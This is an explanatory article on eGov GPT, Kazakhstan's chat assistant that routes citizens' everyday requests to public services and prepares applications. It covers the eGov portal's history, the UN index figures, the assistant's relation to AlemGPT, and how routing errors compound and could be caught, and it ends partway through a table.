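# eGov GPT: Kazakhstan's chat assistant for public services

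## Kazakhstan's online public services before the chat assistant

eGov GPT is a chat assistant that the government of Kazakhstan runs for people who need something from the state. A user describes a situation in ordinary words, and the assistant identifies the public service that fits and prepares the application for it. It opened in April 2026 as a new entrance to eGov, the country's electronic government, a name that covers the eGov.kz portal, the eGov Mobile app and the systems behind them. On 26 August 2026 Rostislav Konyashkin, First Vice Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, said that people could obtain 50 services through it.

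The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development ("the ministry") is responsible for the assistant. Zhaslan Madiyev, who heads the ministry, is also a Deputy Prime Minister. According to a government review on primeminister.kz, the ministry both regulates the digital transformation of the state apparatus and operates the technology for it. So the same body builds the services, writes many of the rules for them and publishes most of the figures about them.

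### Public services and the offices that deliver them

The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On public and socially responsible services* (2013), the law that governs the field, defines a public service as a state function that an agency performs for a person or organisation, whether or not they request it, to give effect to their rights and interests. Zakonpravo.kz's *Article 12. The Register of Public Services* (2013), a copy of the article on the official list of services, adds that the person has a right to demand the service and that the service aims at a result.

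Some services provide a document, such as the certificate of no criminal record that someone may need for a new job. Others create an entry in the state's records. When parents register a newborn, for example, child benefits and a kindergarten place depend on that entry. The full list has more than 1,300 services.

The older way to obtain a public service is to visit a Public Service Center, a state office where people apply for and collect documents in person. A state company called Government for Citizens runs the centers, some of which the state is now rebuilding for self-service. The applicant shows identification and submits the application with the papers that service requires. A clerk checks the papers against the official list and sends them to the body that decides, often a ministry or a local administration. That body normally returns its result at least a day before the legal deadline,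 and the applicant comes back to collect it. The law calls this the one-stop shop principle. Its stated purpose is to spare people from gathering papers and to limit their direct contact with the officials who decide.

On its eighth anniversary, Government for Citizens counted 1,281 types of service available through it. Of these, 754 were electronic, 486 still involved some paper and 41 existed only on paper. The service people ordered most in 2023 was the digital signature, which they needed to apply from home. They ordered it 3.4 million times.

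### The portal and the app

The government opened eGov.kz on 12 April 2006, following a state programme the president approved in November 2004. NITEC's *The e-Government Portal*, a short history by the state company that operates the system, describes a site that at first held only information about services. Electronic applications came next, then online payment, then combined services that deal with several procedures at once. For example, according to eGov.kz's *Digitalization of Kazakhstan* (2026), parents can register a child's birth, apply for benefits and claim a kindergarten place in one online application.

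The first mobile app, mGov, appeared in 2012, and eGov Mobile replaced it on 2 October 2019, according to eGov.kz. A few months later the pandemic closed offices and restricted movement, and the portal became the main channel between citizens and the state. By April 2026 the portal had over 15 million registered users, and people could apply online for about 90% of all public services.

Use of eGov has moved steadily to the phone. eGov delivered 51.5 million services in 2025, almost half of them in the app, according to gov.kz's *2025 results* (2025). In the first ten months of 2026 it delivered 51 million, nearly two-thirds of them by smartphone, according to Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Rises to 16th Place in UN E-Government Development Index* (2026).

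gov.kz's *Итоги работы за 2025 год* (a summary of results for 2025) reports that the state delivered more than 292.5 million services that year, 94% of them electronically. By that count, eGov handled less than a fifth of the electronic total. Some of the other electronic services go through banks. Аскаров (2026), in *Казахстан вошел в мировой топ-10 по онлайн-госуслугам*, reported that Bank CenterCredit customers can obtain 45 public services in its app. Others may still involve a trip to an office, because the law lets a clerk at a Public Service Center file an electronic application for a visitor, with the visitor's written consent, and sign it with the clerk's own key.

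### Identity checks and shared records

An application has legal consequences, so the state has to know who sent it. It relies mainly on the digital signature, an electronic key that identifies a person and gives the application legal force. The holder's secret key produces a code from the exact text of the document, and a matching public key lets anyone check that code. If someone alters the text afterwards, the check fails.

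People used to select a key file and type its password for every application. In eGov Mobile, they can request a digital signature within minutes, without visiting a center, and link it once to a four-digit PIN or to the phone's face or fingerprint reader, according to gov.kz's *eGov mobile app*. The app also accepts a one-time SMS code if the user has registered the phone number in the Mobile Citizens Database, which ties numbers to people. Since October 2025, users who sign in to the portal with a digital signature must also enter an SMS code from the number 1414, a measure that gov.kz presents as protection against fraud.

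Biometric confirmation, introduced in 2020, compares a person with biometric data in a state database. It differs from a phone's face reader, which only unlocks a key on that device. An older text of the law, in the copy on zakonpravo.kz (2013), made the company behind the Public Service Centers the keeper of the database. Sensitive requests combine several methods. To replace a national identity card online, for example, a person supplies a personal identification number, a registered phone number, a one-time code and biometric data, according to Nationality For All's *Kazakhstan* (2026).

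Once the system has identified the applicant, it can look up much of the information the form requires. One agency's system sends the applicant's personal identification number to another's and receives the matching record. The user profile in eGov Mobile, for example, draws on several state databases to show a person's family members, documents, vehicles and real estate. Since December 2019, a service called Smart Bridge has made it easier to set up such connections between agencies and with private companies, and state bodies now build new systems on a common platform, QazTech. By law, officials may not demand a document that they can get from the state's digital systems.

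The arrangement works only if every database in the chain responds. Аскаров reported that Rubina Lozovaya, a vice-president of Bank CenterCredit, told a conference in Almaty in September 2026 that a delay of even a few minutes makes fewer customers finish their applications. The law now allows a digital waiting list, under which the portal may accept an application during a failure and notify the applicant later.

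### Kazakhstan in the UN ranking

International comparisons rank this system highly. The usual measure is the E-Government Development Index, which the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) publishes every two years. UN DESA's country page ranks Kazakhstan 83rd in 2003, 46th in 2010 and 24th in 2024, when it scored 0.90093 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 2026, the ministry's press service announced 16th place and a score of 0.9363, the figures that Kemelova reported. Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026), a news report on the UN release, partly supports this by reporting that Kazakhstan joined the top rating class, now 21 countries, for the first time, but it does not give the country's rank. That class is the top part of the "very high" band, which starts at 0.75 and which Kazakhstan reached in 2018.

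The index is the plain average of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

Index = (online services + telecommunications infrastructure + human capital) / 3

Human capital here means mostly schooling and literacy. UN DESA's figures for Kazakhstan show how much the parts can diverge.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Online services | 0.9344 | 0.9390 |
| Telecommunications infrastructure | 0.7520 | 0.9235 |
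| Human capital | 0.9021 | 0.8403 |
| Overall index | 0.8628 | 0.9009 |
| World rank | 28 | 24 |

Between those two editions, the online services score hardly changed and the human capital score fell, so the whole gain came from telecommunications. Part of that gain may come from a change of method. In 2024, UN DESA replaced fixed-broadband subscriptions with affordability in the telecommunications score, as described in its *E-Government Survey 2024 Technical Appendix* (2024). Two years earlier, the UN's chief of digital government, Vincenzo Aquaro, had seen room for improvement in Kazakhstan's fixed broadband, as The Astana Times reported in *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia and South Caucasus Region in UN E-Government Index*. In the 2026 results, the ministry reports that Kazakhstan rose from 41st to 13th place in mobile connectivity and internet accessibility.

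The ministry also reports that digital literacy rose about one and a half times. This may refer to the UN's measure of "e-government literacy". For the 2024 edition, researchers assessed this by checking government portals for features such as a search function, user guidance and live chat with a person, rather than by testing citizens.

The online services score comes from the same kind of inspection. Two researchers who know a country's language go through its national portal and main ministry websites with a questionnaire, which had 183 questions in 2024. Most answers score 1 if the feature exists and 0 if not. Transactions score from 0 to 2, and a service gets 2 if a person can complete it online, including paying and receiving the document. Questions about service provision make up 45% of this score, and so about 15% of the whole index.

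For the third of the index that concerns services, the 2024 method has researchers inspect websites, without using web traffic data. That fits poorly with Madiyev's description of the 2026 result: "The UN assesses not websites, but how the government works as a whole." A country can earn full marks for a service that most people never find, and the score would not reflect how many applicants gave up or chose the wrong form. UN DESA names AI chatbots among the new channels that make assessment harder, and accepts that its method may lag behind them. Neither 24th place nor 16th is evidence of how well a chat assistant works.

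### What stayed with the citizen

Digital signatures and linked databases help people who have already opened the right form, but people still had to find that form themselves. The app offers a short list of popular services and a full catalogue by category, both using official names. In a list of health services on gov.kz, signing up with a local clinic is listed as "attachment to a medical organisation providing primary health care". Two neighbouring entries are for the issue of a "sheet" and a "certificate" of temporary incapacity for work, and anyone off sick has to know which to request.

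Each service has its own regulation, which sets out who qualifies and what they must submit, and the agency can refuse applicants who do not meet these conditions. Automatic filling does not help much with this, because every field can be correct even when the applicant has chosen the wrong form or does not qualify for the benefit.

For some services, the state has tried to remove the need to search. In what the law calls a proactive service, the agency first sends a message to the person's registered phone, and the person then agrees to receive the service. Madiyev has described the next task as building a government that contacts people before they think of turning to it. That can work after a birth, which leaves a record. It is much harder to see how it would work for someone thinking of opening a shop, because no database holds that intention until the person tells somebody.

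Large language models offer another way to find public services. Developers train these programs on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. This training also lets them interpret and answer questions in everyday wording, so a user can write "we've just had a baby, what do we need to do?" without knowing the name of any service. Because the models generate likely text, their answers can also be fluent but false.

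An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action towards a goal and other software carries it out. An agent for public services might search the catalogue, request a record from a database, fill in a field, check the result and then choose the next action. Its mistakes can be more serious than a chatbot's wrong answers, which the user may still notice, because an agent can send an official an application for the wrong service.

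Kazakh officials began using language models before citizens had a chat assistant that prepares applications. Since 19 May 2025, several ministries have piloted an assistant inside eOtinish, the state's platform for complaints and appeals. It summarizes each appeal, sorts it by topic and drafts a reply, and officials rate the drafts. The pilot has processed more than 65,000 appeals, according to eGov.kz. In August 2025, eGov Mobile added a tool for citizens called eGov AI, which gov.kz describes as an intelligent search. In mid-April 2026, eGov.kz reported that AlemGPT, a multi-agent platform meant to carry requests through to completion, was still in testing.

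## What was announced, and how the assistant came about

The assistant that opened to the public that same month had a different name, eGov GPT. Konyashkin made the statement about its 50 services on 26 August 2026 at the Alem.ai International Center for Artificial Intelligence, where officials were presenting the action plan for Digital Qazaqstan, the national digital strategy. He said people could already get these services "simply in a chat format". The Astana Times reported his remarks the next day in *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT* (2026).

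Konyashkin also compared the assistant with ChatGPT, saying that people who already use ChatGPT can talk to eGov GPT in the same way and receive government services. Neither this comparison nor the "GPT" in the name shows which language model the assistant uses.

The announcement dates from August, though gov.kz's repost of the article can make it look like September news. The Government of Kazakhstan's copy (2026) is undated and was online by 2 September. According to its text, Konyashkin made his remarks on 26 August, and it links to the newspaper's version of 27 August.

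By then the assistant had been running for four months. Madiyev had told a government session on 11 August that eGov GPT started work in April and offered 50 services, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *All State Bodies of Kazakhstan Transferred to Unified QazTech Development Platform*. So Konyashkin was repeating a figure the minister had given 15 days earlier, not announcing a launch or an increase. The government's account of the August session doesn't give the exact day of the launch.

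### From answering questions to preparing applications

Officials had wanted a conversational interface for eGov for at least two years. In February 2024 Bagdat Mussin, then minister for digital development, told a conference in Almaty that Kazakhstan had begun work on its own equivalent of ChatGPT. It would process citizens' documents and answer their questions around the clock, according to Ratel.kz's *Kazakhstan starts development of ChatGPT analog* (2024).

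The first working tools were narrower, and one was in use a year before eGov GPT opened. By April 2025 the state's contact center had a voice bot that advised callers on 60 services and could itself provide 10, including birth certificates and certificates of no criminal record, as El.kz reported in *Kazakhstan introduces AI to state services* (2025).

eGov AI followed on 14 August 2025, as an icon beside the search bar in eGov Mobile. A user asks a question, and the assistant explains the steps in plain language and, where needed, opens the right section or service. eGov.kz's *New version of the eGov Mobile application is now available* (2025) describes this as help with finding information, which leaves the form to the user. The same update added a catalogue of life situations, such as restoring lost documents or getting a driving licence. The user picks a situation and answers a short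 questionnaire, and the app returns a personalised set of instructions. This resembles what eGov GPT later offered, except that the user has to choose from a fixed list instead of writing freely.

Slides from a December 2025 webinar of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, list a version of eGov AI with a confusingly similar name, "eGov AI (based on GPT)". They describe it as a custom agent built into GPT to help with public services. It was probably a tool inside OpenAI's ChatGPT, because Astana Hub, the national technology park, had quoted Madiyev on plans to offer such assistants on both eGov and ChatGPT. The slides don't connect it with the assistant that opened in April.

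Preparing the application became part of the plan with AlemGPT. On 6 January 2026 Madiyev told a government meeting that the ministry had built and was testing this multi-agent platform, in which several AI agents share the work. A slide at the meeting showed a move from navigating the eGov website to chatting with an assistant, according to Tengrinews' *All public services to be moved to AlemGPT in Kazakhstan*. El.kz's *AI for public services* (2026) reports that users would describe what they needed, and AlemGPT would offer suitable services, help fill in the data, check the steps and see the request through to a result.

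On 2 April Dmitry Mun, a vice-minister at the ministry, gave a fuller account at a forum in Shymkent. Mun said people would be able to use AlemGPT by voice. To move a child to another school, a parent would only have to say so, and an agent would select the options, fetch the data and ask the parent to confirm with biometrics. In El.kz's *How 50 AI agents to transform the lives of Kazakhstanis by 2027* (2026), Mun describes all this in the future tense. The article describes only one tool for citizens as already working inside eGov, the AI consultant in eGov Mobile. It does not mention eGov GPT, which opened before the end of the month.

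### How eGov GPT relates to AlemGPT

eGov GPT may be AlemGPT under a new name, though none of the official statements or news reports cited here explains how the two names relate. In January the ministry wanted AlemGPT to become a universal digital assistant for dealing with the state, and in August Madiyev set almost the same goal for eGov GPT. *AI E-Government in Kazakhstan Expands Into Jobs and Benefits* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) describes eGov GPT as something the government "was testing earlier this year", and the test Madiyev announced in January was of AlemGPT.

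The ministry's written answer to El.kz in February suggests instead that AlemGPT is the larger system. El.kz's *AlemGPT and national language models* (2026), which draws on that answer, describes AlemGPT as the foundation for AI assistants within eGov, automated processing of public inquiries and analytical tools for officials. On this reading, eGov GPT is one product built on AlemGPT. Towards the end, the article confusingly calls AlemGPT a national language model, although the ministry had defined it as a platform for delivering services from start to finish.

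The ministry used both names in October. On 3 October a forum in Astana awarded its government technology prize to eGov's operator, NITEC, for "eGov.GPT". (The ministry helped to organise the forum, so the prize is weak evidence of quality.) On 23 October Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, visited a self-service center. The Government of Kazakhstan's *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (2026) calls the assistant there "alem.gpt", but the government's August report had said that eGov GPT was on the terminals in such centers.

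The February description fits most of this. If AlemGPT is the platform and eGov GPT is the part citizens use, it makes sense that eGov.kz still listed AlemGPT as in testing in mid-April, the month eGov GPT opened. But this is an inference, and the names may simply have been used loosely or changed over time. The October release, which calls the assistant itself alem.gpt, fits that explanation at least as well.

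### Digital Qazaqstan and the single entrance

Digital Qazaqstan, the strategy behind the August event, covers digital technology and AI up to 2029. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev approved it in June 2026. At the 11 August session, Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov gave the ministry one week to finish agreeing the action plan with other agencies, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Year of Digitalization and AI, Implementation of the Digital Qazaqstan Strategy*. That deadline explains why officials were presenting the plan two weeks later.

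The strategy has 20 initiatives under three headings: citizens, businesses and the state itself. For citizens, the main target is to cut delivery times for public services and social support by at least half. Other targets include doubling exports of IT services and halving inspections at businesses that follow the rules. According to the Government of Kazakhstan, Aliya Ospanova, who heads the state's Digital Government Support Centre, told the October forum that the country should judge digital transformation by its outcomes for people, the government and the economy, not by the number of technologies it introduces. The published goals for eGov GPT, by contrast, are a number of services and a share of requests.

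The assistant's place in the strategy is less clear than the speeches suggest. Digital Qazaqstan favours proactive services, which citizens receive without having to apply, while eGov GPT makes applying easier. On 11 August, Prime Minister Bektenov pursued both aims. He told the ministry to raise the number of services in eGov GPT to 150 by the end of the year, and to list services that the state could begin to provide instantly in 2026, on the model of benefits for mothers of large families. As the state provides more services this way, people will need the assistant for fewer of them.

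Madiyev told the same session that eGov GPT should become "a universal AI assistant" for everything that passes between the state and citizens, The Astana Times reported in *eGov GPT Expansion Advances Kazakhstan's Digital Government Push* (2026). If every ministry builds its own assistant, citizens will have to work out which one to ask, just as they used to have to find the right form.

The government has apparently ordered central bodies to stop building their own AI agents for citizens unless those agents connect to eGov GPT. The evidence for this order is thin. Elliott Ahn mentions it in an opinion article for The Astana Times, *Kazakhstan Should Test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian* (2026), but doesn't give a date, cite a document or name who issued it. It is unknown how the government would enforce the order or whether it applies to local administrations.

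Two earlier rules make the order plausible. In October 2025 the government barred state bodies from developing separate mobile apps and told them to put their services on eGov and Aitu, a domestic messaging platform, according to Kazakhstan Today (2025). Since the start of 2026, a moratorium Tokayev imposed by decree has also stopped agencies from creating new information systems outside QazTech. A rule for AI agents would extend the same policy.

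As Ahn describes it, the order does not forbid specialised agents. In April, Mun had spoken of an "ecosystem" of more than 50 agents, with legal and tax consultants on the way and an "AI Therapist" on trial in 38 clinics. eGov GPT could pass each request to the right agent, so citizens would not have to search for it. But this would also give the ministry control over access to other agencies' tools, and a routing mistake could affect services that those agencies run well.

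### Which 50 services

None of the official reports or news articles cited here lists the 50 services. The ministry says they are the most in demand and account for about 30% of citizens' requests. They make up less than 4% of the services on the official register.

Officials have given only examples. Тастанова reported in *Незримый ассистент* (2026) that on 11 August Madiyev gave "I need a residence registration" and "my child is starting school this year" as messages a user might write. Registering an address is a single, well-defined service. The school message probably leads to first-grade enrolment, a service that the state had just rebuilt on QazTech and that had processed more than 365,000 applications by August. Mun's example of moving a child between schools was about AlemGPT and came before eGov GPT opened, and that service may or may not be on the list.

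Two examples are too few to show how many of the 50 services simply issue a certificate and how many need approval that an official could refuse. It is also unclear how the ministry counts services, for instance whether registering at an address and deregistering from it are one service or two.

The number 50 also appears in official plans as a count of AI agents. According to Astana Hub, the ministry planned to develop 50 agents by the end of 2026, and Mun's "more than 50" in April also referred to agents. By mid-2026 state bodies and citizens already had over 50 specialised agents on the National AI Platform, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Внедрение новых цифровых государственных услуг* (2026), a note on new digital services. One agent might handle many services, so the number of agents doesn't show how many services people can get through eGov GPT.

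### From 50 services to 150

Accounts of the expansion differ on the target. The Astana Times reported on 27 August that at least "another 150" services would join by the end of the year, which would make about 200. But Bektenov had instructed officials on 11 August to raise the total to 150, and Madiyev confirmed that target on 6 October, so "another" is probably a mistake.

In October, Madiyev told a government session on progress with Digital Qazaqstan that eGov GPT offered 51 services and would cover the 150 most in demand, with 80% of all traffic, by the end of the year. In August, the year-end goal had been 70%. Astana TV's *Жыл соңына дейін eGov GPT арқылы 150-ге жуық қызмет қолжетімді болады* (2026) also reports two later goals. AI-based services are to make up 40% of the total by 2028, though the report is unclear about whether this means 40% of the types of service or of the services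 people receive. By 2029, obtaining a service should take half as long, which is also the strategy's target.

By these figures, the ministry had added one service in eight weeks and had 12 weeks left to add 99. The pace could still pick up. Madiyev has said that agencies must rebuild all their services for the new portal, eGov 3.0, and that central bodies need to speed this up. If a service must be rebuilt before it can join eGov GPT, many could become ready at about the same time. However, the ministry has not given this as the reason for the slow start, and on 30 November, a month before the deadline, Ahn still put the number of services at about 50.

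## How a chat message becomes a public service

Konyashkin's phrase "simply in a chat format" could mean anything from a useful answer to a finished certificate. In a strict sense, a person obtains a service by chat if they describe what they need in their own words, the assistant chooses the service and prepares the application, and the person confirms it and receives the result without applying again elsewhere. The agency still decides, so it can refuse a request even if every step was completed correctly.

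eGov AI, the earlier assistant in eGov Mobile, does not deliver services by this definition, because the user still has to fill in the form. Advising on a service is much easier than delivering it. El.kz reported that the state contact center's voice bot advised on six times as many services as it could provide.

An online form delivers a service only to people who have found it. Someone who registers a new address through the catalogue may end up with the same entry in the same register as someone who used the chat, but has to work out which service fits their situation. The chat assistant does that matching, known as routing, for the user.

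An AI agent that acted without confirmation would go beyond the definition, because it could submit an application the person had never approved. Proactive services can look like this, since primeminister.kz's *Innovations in public services* describes them as removing the need for applications, but by law the person must still agree before the service begins. In its August account, the Government of Kazakhstan describes eGov GPT as capable of "independently selecting and processing public services", which leaves unclear whether the user approves anything. eGov normally requires applicants to prove their identity and sign, so "independently" probably refers to choosing the service and preparing the paperwork, not signing it.

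eGov had a chat service before eGov GPT. eGov.kz's *Obtaining services through Telegram-bot* describes a Telegram bot that issues documents, including certificates of criminal record and of registered property rights. Users first have to link their phone number to their portal profile with a digital signature. The bot offers a set list of documents, so users need to know which one to ask for, whereas eGov GPT is meant to work that out from the user's description.

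### The steps between message and result

Officials have described some steps of this process for eGov GPT and others only for AlemGPT, which may or may not be the same system. The remaining steps are inferences from how eGov handles other applications. In the table, "documented" means that officials have publicly described the step, not that anyone outside the government has tested it.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
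|---|---|---|
| Identification | eGov establishes who is asking | Inferred |
| Interpretation | The assistant works out the need from ordinary words | Documented |
| Routing | It matches the need with a public service | Documented |
| Clarification | It asks for missing details or offers a choice | Dialogue documented; choice of services described only for AlemGPT |
| Filling in | It completes the application, partly from state records | Preparation documented; use of records described only for AlemGPT |
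| User's check | The person reads the completed application | Inferred |
| Confirmation | The person approves it in a legally valid way | Described only for AlemGPT |
| Submission | The application goes to the responsible agency | Documented in outline |
| Decision | The agency grants or refuses it | Inferred |
| Delivery | The document, registration or refusal reaches the person | Documented in outline; channel inferred |

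Most of what is documented comes from one speech, Madiyev's report to the government on 11 August, and news outlets described it differently. According to Тастанова, the assistant itself prepares the application and carries the matter through to a result. Ак Жайык's *В Казахстане запустили обновлённый портал eGov 3.0* reports that it helps prepare the application and accompanies the request until the result arrives. "Helps prepare" could mean only opening a half-completed form. Because these reports share a source, their agreement on the other steps adds little evidence.

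*Госуслуги - без проблем* (Тимофеев, 2026) reports on a new digital office in the northern city of Kostanay, where visitors use self-service terminals with eGov GPT. The regional governor, Kumar Aksakalov, said the assistant holds a dialogue with visitors and helps them at every stage, from application to result. This account from outside the ministry supports the clarification step, but the article gives no example of a question the assistant asks.

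Anyone can ask a general question anonymously, but the assistant must identify users before it can look up their children or current address. People using eGov Mobile have usually signed in already. A terminal in a public office has to identify each new visitor.

Developers generally route a message to a service in one of two ways. They can give a language model the message and the list of services and require it to answer with one item from the list. Or they can use software that converts the message and every service description into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then picks the description closest to the message. Either method can also rank the services, so that if the top two are nearly tied, the software can ask the user a question instead of guessing. Officials have not said which method eGov GPT uses.

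AlemGPT was apparently meant to work this way, since the January slide that Tengrinews described had the system suggesting available services. Offering options lets users correct a misunderstanding, but it also leaves them with some of the choosing they came to the chat to avoid.

Once the service is chosen, state records can fill in some of the application, such as the applicant's name and family members, but only the user can supply the rest. In February, the ministry told El.kz that AlemGPT exchanges information with government systems and processes data and applications automatically. eGov GPT probably does the same, since the ministry says it prepares applications and eGov's existing forms already draw on state records.

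El.kz's January article described AlemGPT as checking that actions were correct. This check is automatic, and only the user can judge whether the application is the one they wanted. In Mun's description of AlemGPT, the person then confirms with biometrics. eGov also has other confirmation methods, which vary by service. People can sign requests on the portal by scanning a QR code with the app, according to gov.kz, and this would also suit a terminal. A service description on gov.kz says a one-time password is enough only for some types of service. The 50 services may therefore end in different confirmation screens.

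After submission, the outcome depends on the agency. Some decisions require little more than a database lookup. The same gov.kz description covers a check on whether a debtor may leave the country, which the Ministry of Justice provides free within 15 minutes. Other applications need an official to weigh the facts. The ministry's promise to carry a matter "to a result" cannot be a promise of approval, because even a well-prepared application should fail if the applicant does not qualify.

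The result probably arrives through eGov Mobile's existing channels. According to eGov.kz, the app has grouped service status notices in its messages section and displayed identity cards and birth certificates on the home page since the 2025 update.

### The ministry's two examples

In the simpler of Madiyev's examples, a user writes, "I need to register my address." The user asks in Russian for a *propiska*, the everyday Soviet-era word for residence registration, so the assistant has to connect it with the official name. The state already holds the person's name, identification number and old address. The only essential fact it lacks is the new address, which the message doesn't include either.

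The assistant therefore has to ask at least one question. It might then look up the building in the state's address records, ask whether the move is permanent, and show the old and new addresses side by side for the user to confirm, though this sequence is an inference. The end of the process is better documented, because Madiyev told the same session that people across the country could register their residence almost entirely online. That service already worked before the chat was introduced, and eGov GPT only has to add the first steps.

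"My child is starting school this year" is harder to interpret because it only states a fact. The assistant has to infer that the parent needs to submit an application, most likely for first-grade enrolment. If state records show one child of the right age, the assistant can suggest applying for that child. If they show twins, it needs to ask whether the application is for one or both. It also has to ask which school the family wants, because no database can contain that choice in advance.

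Madiyev said the rebuilt enrolment service had been running for a second month without a failure. This is good evidence about the system that receives the applications, but weak evidence about the chat. If the assistant chose the wrong child or school, the enrolment system could still accept the application without any technical failure.

The parent may also need more than enrolment. A low-income family might qualify for help with school costs without knowing that it exists. If the assistant treats each message as a request for one service, it can complete the enrolment and never mention this help. Officials describe users as presenting a "life situation", which suggests a broader answer, but their examples only show the assistant finding the service that the user needs.

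### Requests that are harder to complete

Ahn gives the example of a woman who has lost her identity card and asks for a new one in a mixture of Kazakh and Russian. The assistant should either find the right service and guide her through the application, or detect that she needs a consultant's help. Finding the service may be easier than completing the application. Someone who lost a phone together with a wallet cannot receive the one-time code needed to replace the card online, and would probably have to visit an office.

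Even if the online application works, the applicant still has to receive a physical card. The Times of Central Asia reports that the authorities plan to let people apply for identity cards at terminals and collect them from parcel lockers, including at weekends. A trip to a locker does not change the answer under the strict definition, because the person has already applied. If she has to go to an office to prove her identity and apply again, the assistant has only told her where to go. It is not known whether replacement cards are among the 50 services.

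With a small change of circumstances, the message in the address example could fit two services. A person who writes that they need a *propiska* may want to register at a new address, or they may need a certificate of their current registration because an employer has asked for proof. An unnecessary certificate does no harm, but an unwanted change of address alters an official record. The assistant should therefore ask before changing a record, even when it is fairly sure what the person wants, but it can guess when the worst outcome is an unneeded document.

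A tenant who registers in someone else's flat normally needs the owner's agreement. Even after completing every step in the chat, the tenant cannot finish until the owner has been identified and has agreed separately. The assistant could send the owner a request, hold the application open and tell the tenant when the owner replies. If it instead tells the tenant to arrange the consent and start again later, the chat has not delivered the service. Officials describe a dialogue between the assistant and one user, and none of the accounts cited here explains what happens when a second person is involved.

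Most messages to eGov GPT could be about something it cannot deliver. The 50 services it offers cover only about 30% of citizens' requests, so if people brought it the same mix of needs, about seven messages in ten would fall outside the list. The real share may be lower, since people may learn what the assistant can do, and a terminal may display the available services.

A routing system needs a "none of these" option. Without one, a model that has to pick one of 50 services will pick the closest and may confidently offer the user the wrong one. The assistant could instead say that the service is not available in the chat and link to the ordinary form, or call a consultant if the person is in an office. Both are useful, though neither counts as obtaining the service by chat. In January, El.kz said that handling non-standard cases and complex situations was especially important for AlemGPT.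 The ministry has not explained how eGov GPT deals with them.

The planned expansion to 150 services, three times as many, should reduce this problem because more requests will have a match. It may also worsen the ambiguous cases, because more services will resemble each other. For example, a router can confuse permanent and temporary residence registration only if both are on its list.

### How small errors add up

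A request can fail at any of these steps, so a system can be quite reliable at each one and still disappoint many users. Suppose that a request has to pass through five steps: interpretation, routing, clarification, filling in and submission. Suppose also that each step goes right 97% of the time, and that a mistake at one has no bearing on the others. These figures are purely illustrative and do not describe eGov GPT. The share of requests in which everything goes right is then

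0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.86

If a request takes five steps and each goes right 97% of the time, about 14 requests in every 100 would go wrong somewhere. For 97% of whole requests to succeed, each step would have to go right about 99.4% of the time. Spoken requests add a sixth step, because software first has to turn the speech into text. At 97% per step, about 83% of spoken requests would succeed.

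In practice, the same request often fails at several steps, because a misread message tends to cause errors at later ones. For a given error rate at each step, this overlap raises the share of requests that succeed. If the same 3% of requests failed at all five steps, 97% would succeed. If no request failed at more than one step, 85% would succeed, so the 86% figure is close to the worst case.

The ministry would gain more from improving its weakest step than from polishing the rest. In remarks on Astana Hub's site, apparently from 2025, Mun said that the first AI agent for obtaining government services was 75% accurate. Staff at Public Service Centers were sending it hundreds of questions a day to find its weak areas. If routing worked only 75% of the time in the example above and the other four steps stayed at 97%, about 66% of requests would succeed. Mun was describing an earlier assistant,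 and eGov GPT may do much better.

These percentages count all failures equally, though some are much easier to fix than others. Before confirmation, a user can usually deal with a mistake in a minute by rephrasing the message, correcting a field or opening the ordinary form instead. eGov Mobile's older questionnaire on life situations already lets users answer the questions again and get an alternative if the suggested solution does not work.

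A user who finds a mistake after submitting an application may have to withdraw it or wait for a refusal before starting again. The delay might be harmless when the application is for a certificate, but serious when a parent is applying for a school place near the deadline. Mistakes are hardest to undo once the agency has acted on the application. Because agencies look up one another's records, a wrong address could spread from one service to the next, and the person might discover it months later in a different office. A benefit that the assistant never mentioned may go unnoticed for even longer, since the family receives no document or refusal that would reveal the omission.

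The Times of Central Asia distinguishes a chatbot that suggests the wrong service from an algorithm that wrongly judges whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The distinction is fair for most requests, because the user can still reject a bad suggestion. It is less reassuring when filing the wrong application leaves too little time for the right one, or when the user cannot recognise the mistake. In those cases, responsibility for the damage is a legal question.

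### What a fixed form can catch

Developers can prevent many of these mistakes by limiting the language model to choosing a service from the official list and suggesting values for the blanks in a fixed form. Conventional software handles everything else. A model that can only choose from 50 services cannot invent a new one, and if the software copies the fee and the time limit from the official description, the model cannot make those up either. The ministry has not explained how eGov GPT divides this work, but the services already had forms, so the assistant very likely uses them.

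The software can then apply rules to the completed form and reject it if an identification number has the wrong number of digits, an address is not in the state's records, or a signature is missing. For school enrolment, it can compare the child's date of birth with the age limits and check that the applicant is the child's parent. These checks are good at catching plausible values that a language model has made up.

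Rules that check entries are much less useful when the wrong value is a real one. If the user lives in flat 21 and the assistant enters flat 12, both flats may be in the address records. A rule would catch the mistake only if it compared the entry with something else, such as the owner's name.

The checks are weakest against a correct application for the wrong service. Suppose someone is staying with a relative for six months and wants a temporary registration, but the assistant prepares a permanent one. The name and number are right, the address exists and the relative agrees. Every field passes because the rules check the application against the conditions for permanent registration, which it meets. The form has no field for what the person wanted, which appears only in the original message.

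As a rough illustration, if rules caught and corrected half of the mistakes at every step except routing in the earlier example, the share of successful requests would rise from 86% to about 91%. If half of the routing mistakes were also corrected, it would reach about 93%. A second language model could check for routing mistakes by comparing the message with the chosen service, but if it resembles the first, it may misread the message in the same way.

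That leaves the user, who knows what they meant but may not know the official names of the services. Many people will use the assistant for that reason, so a confirmation screen that shows only the service's name gives them little to check. A sentence describing the effect would help more. If the screen said "Your permanent address will change from your own flat to your relative's", the person staying for six months would have a good chance of noticing the mistake before signing.

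## The language models, computers and personal data behind the assistant

Before a user sees the confirmation screen, a language model running on a powerful processor has interpreted their message, and other software has probably fetched their records through a data gateway. Officials have described most of these parts but have said much less about how eGov GPT connects them.

NITEC's *National Artificial Intelligence Platform*, the state company's page about the platform where agencies build AI agents, has the closest thing to a public diagram. It shows a chain running from supercomputers to national models, AI agents and public services. NITEC lists "E-Gov AI" among its live products and says it lets people describe their situation and routes them to the right service. That is the older assistant's name, but the description fits eGov GPT better.

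| Layer | What it does | Evidence that eGov GPT uses it |
|---|---|---|
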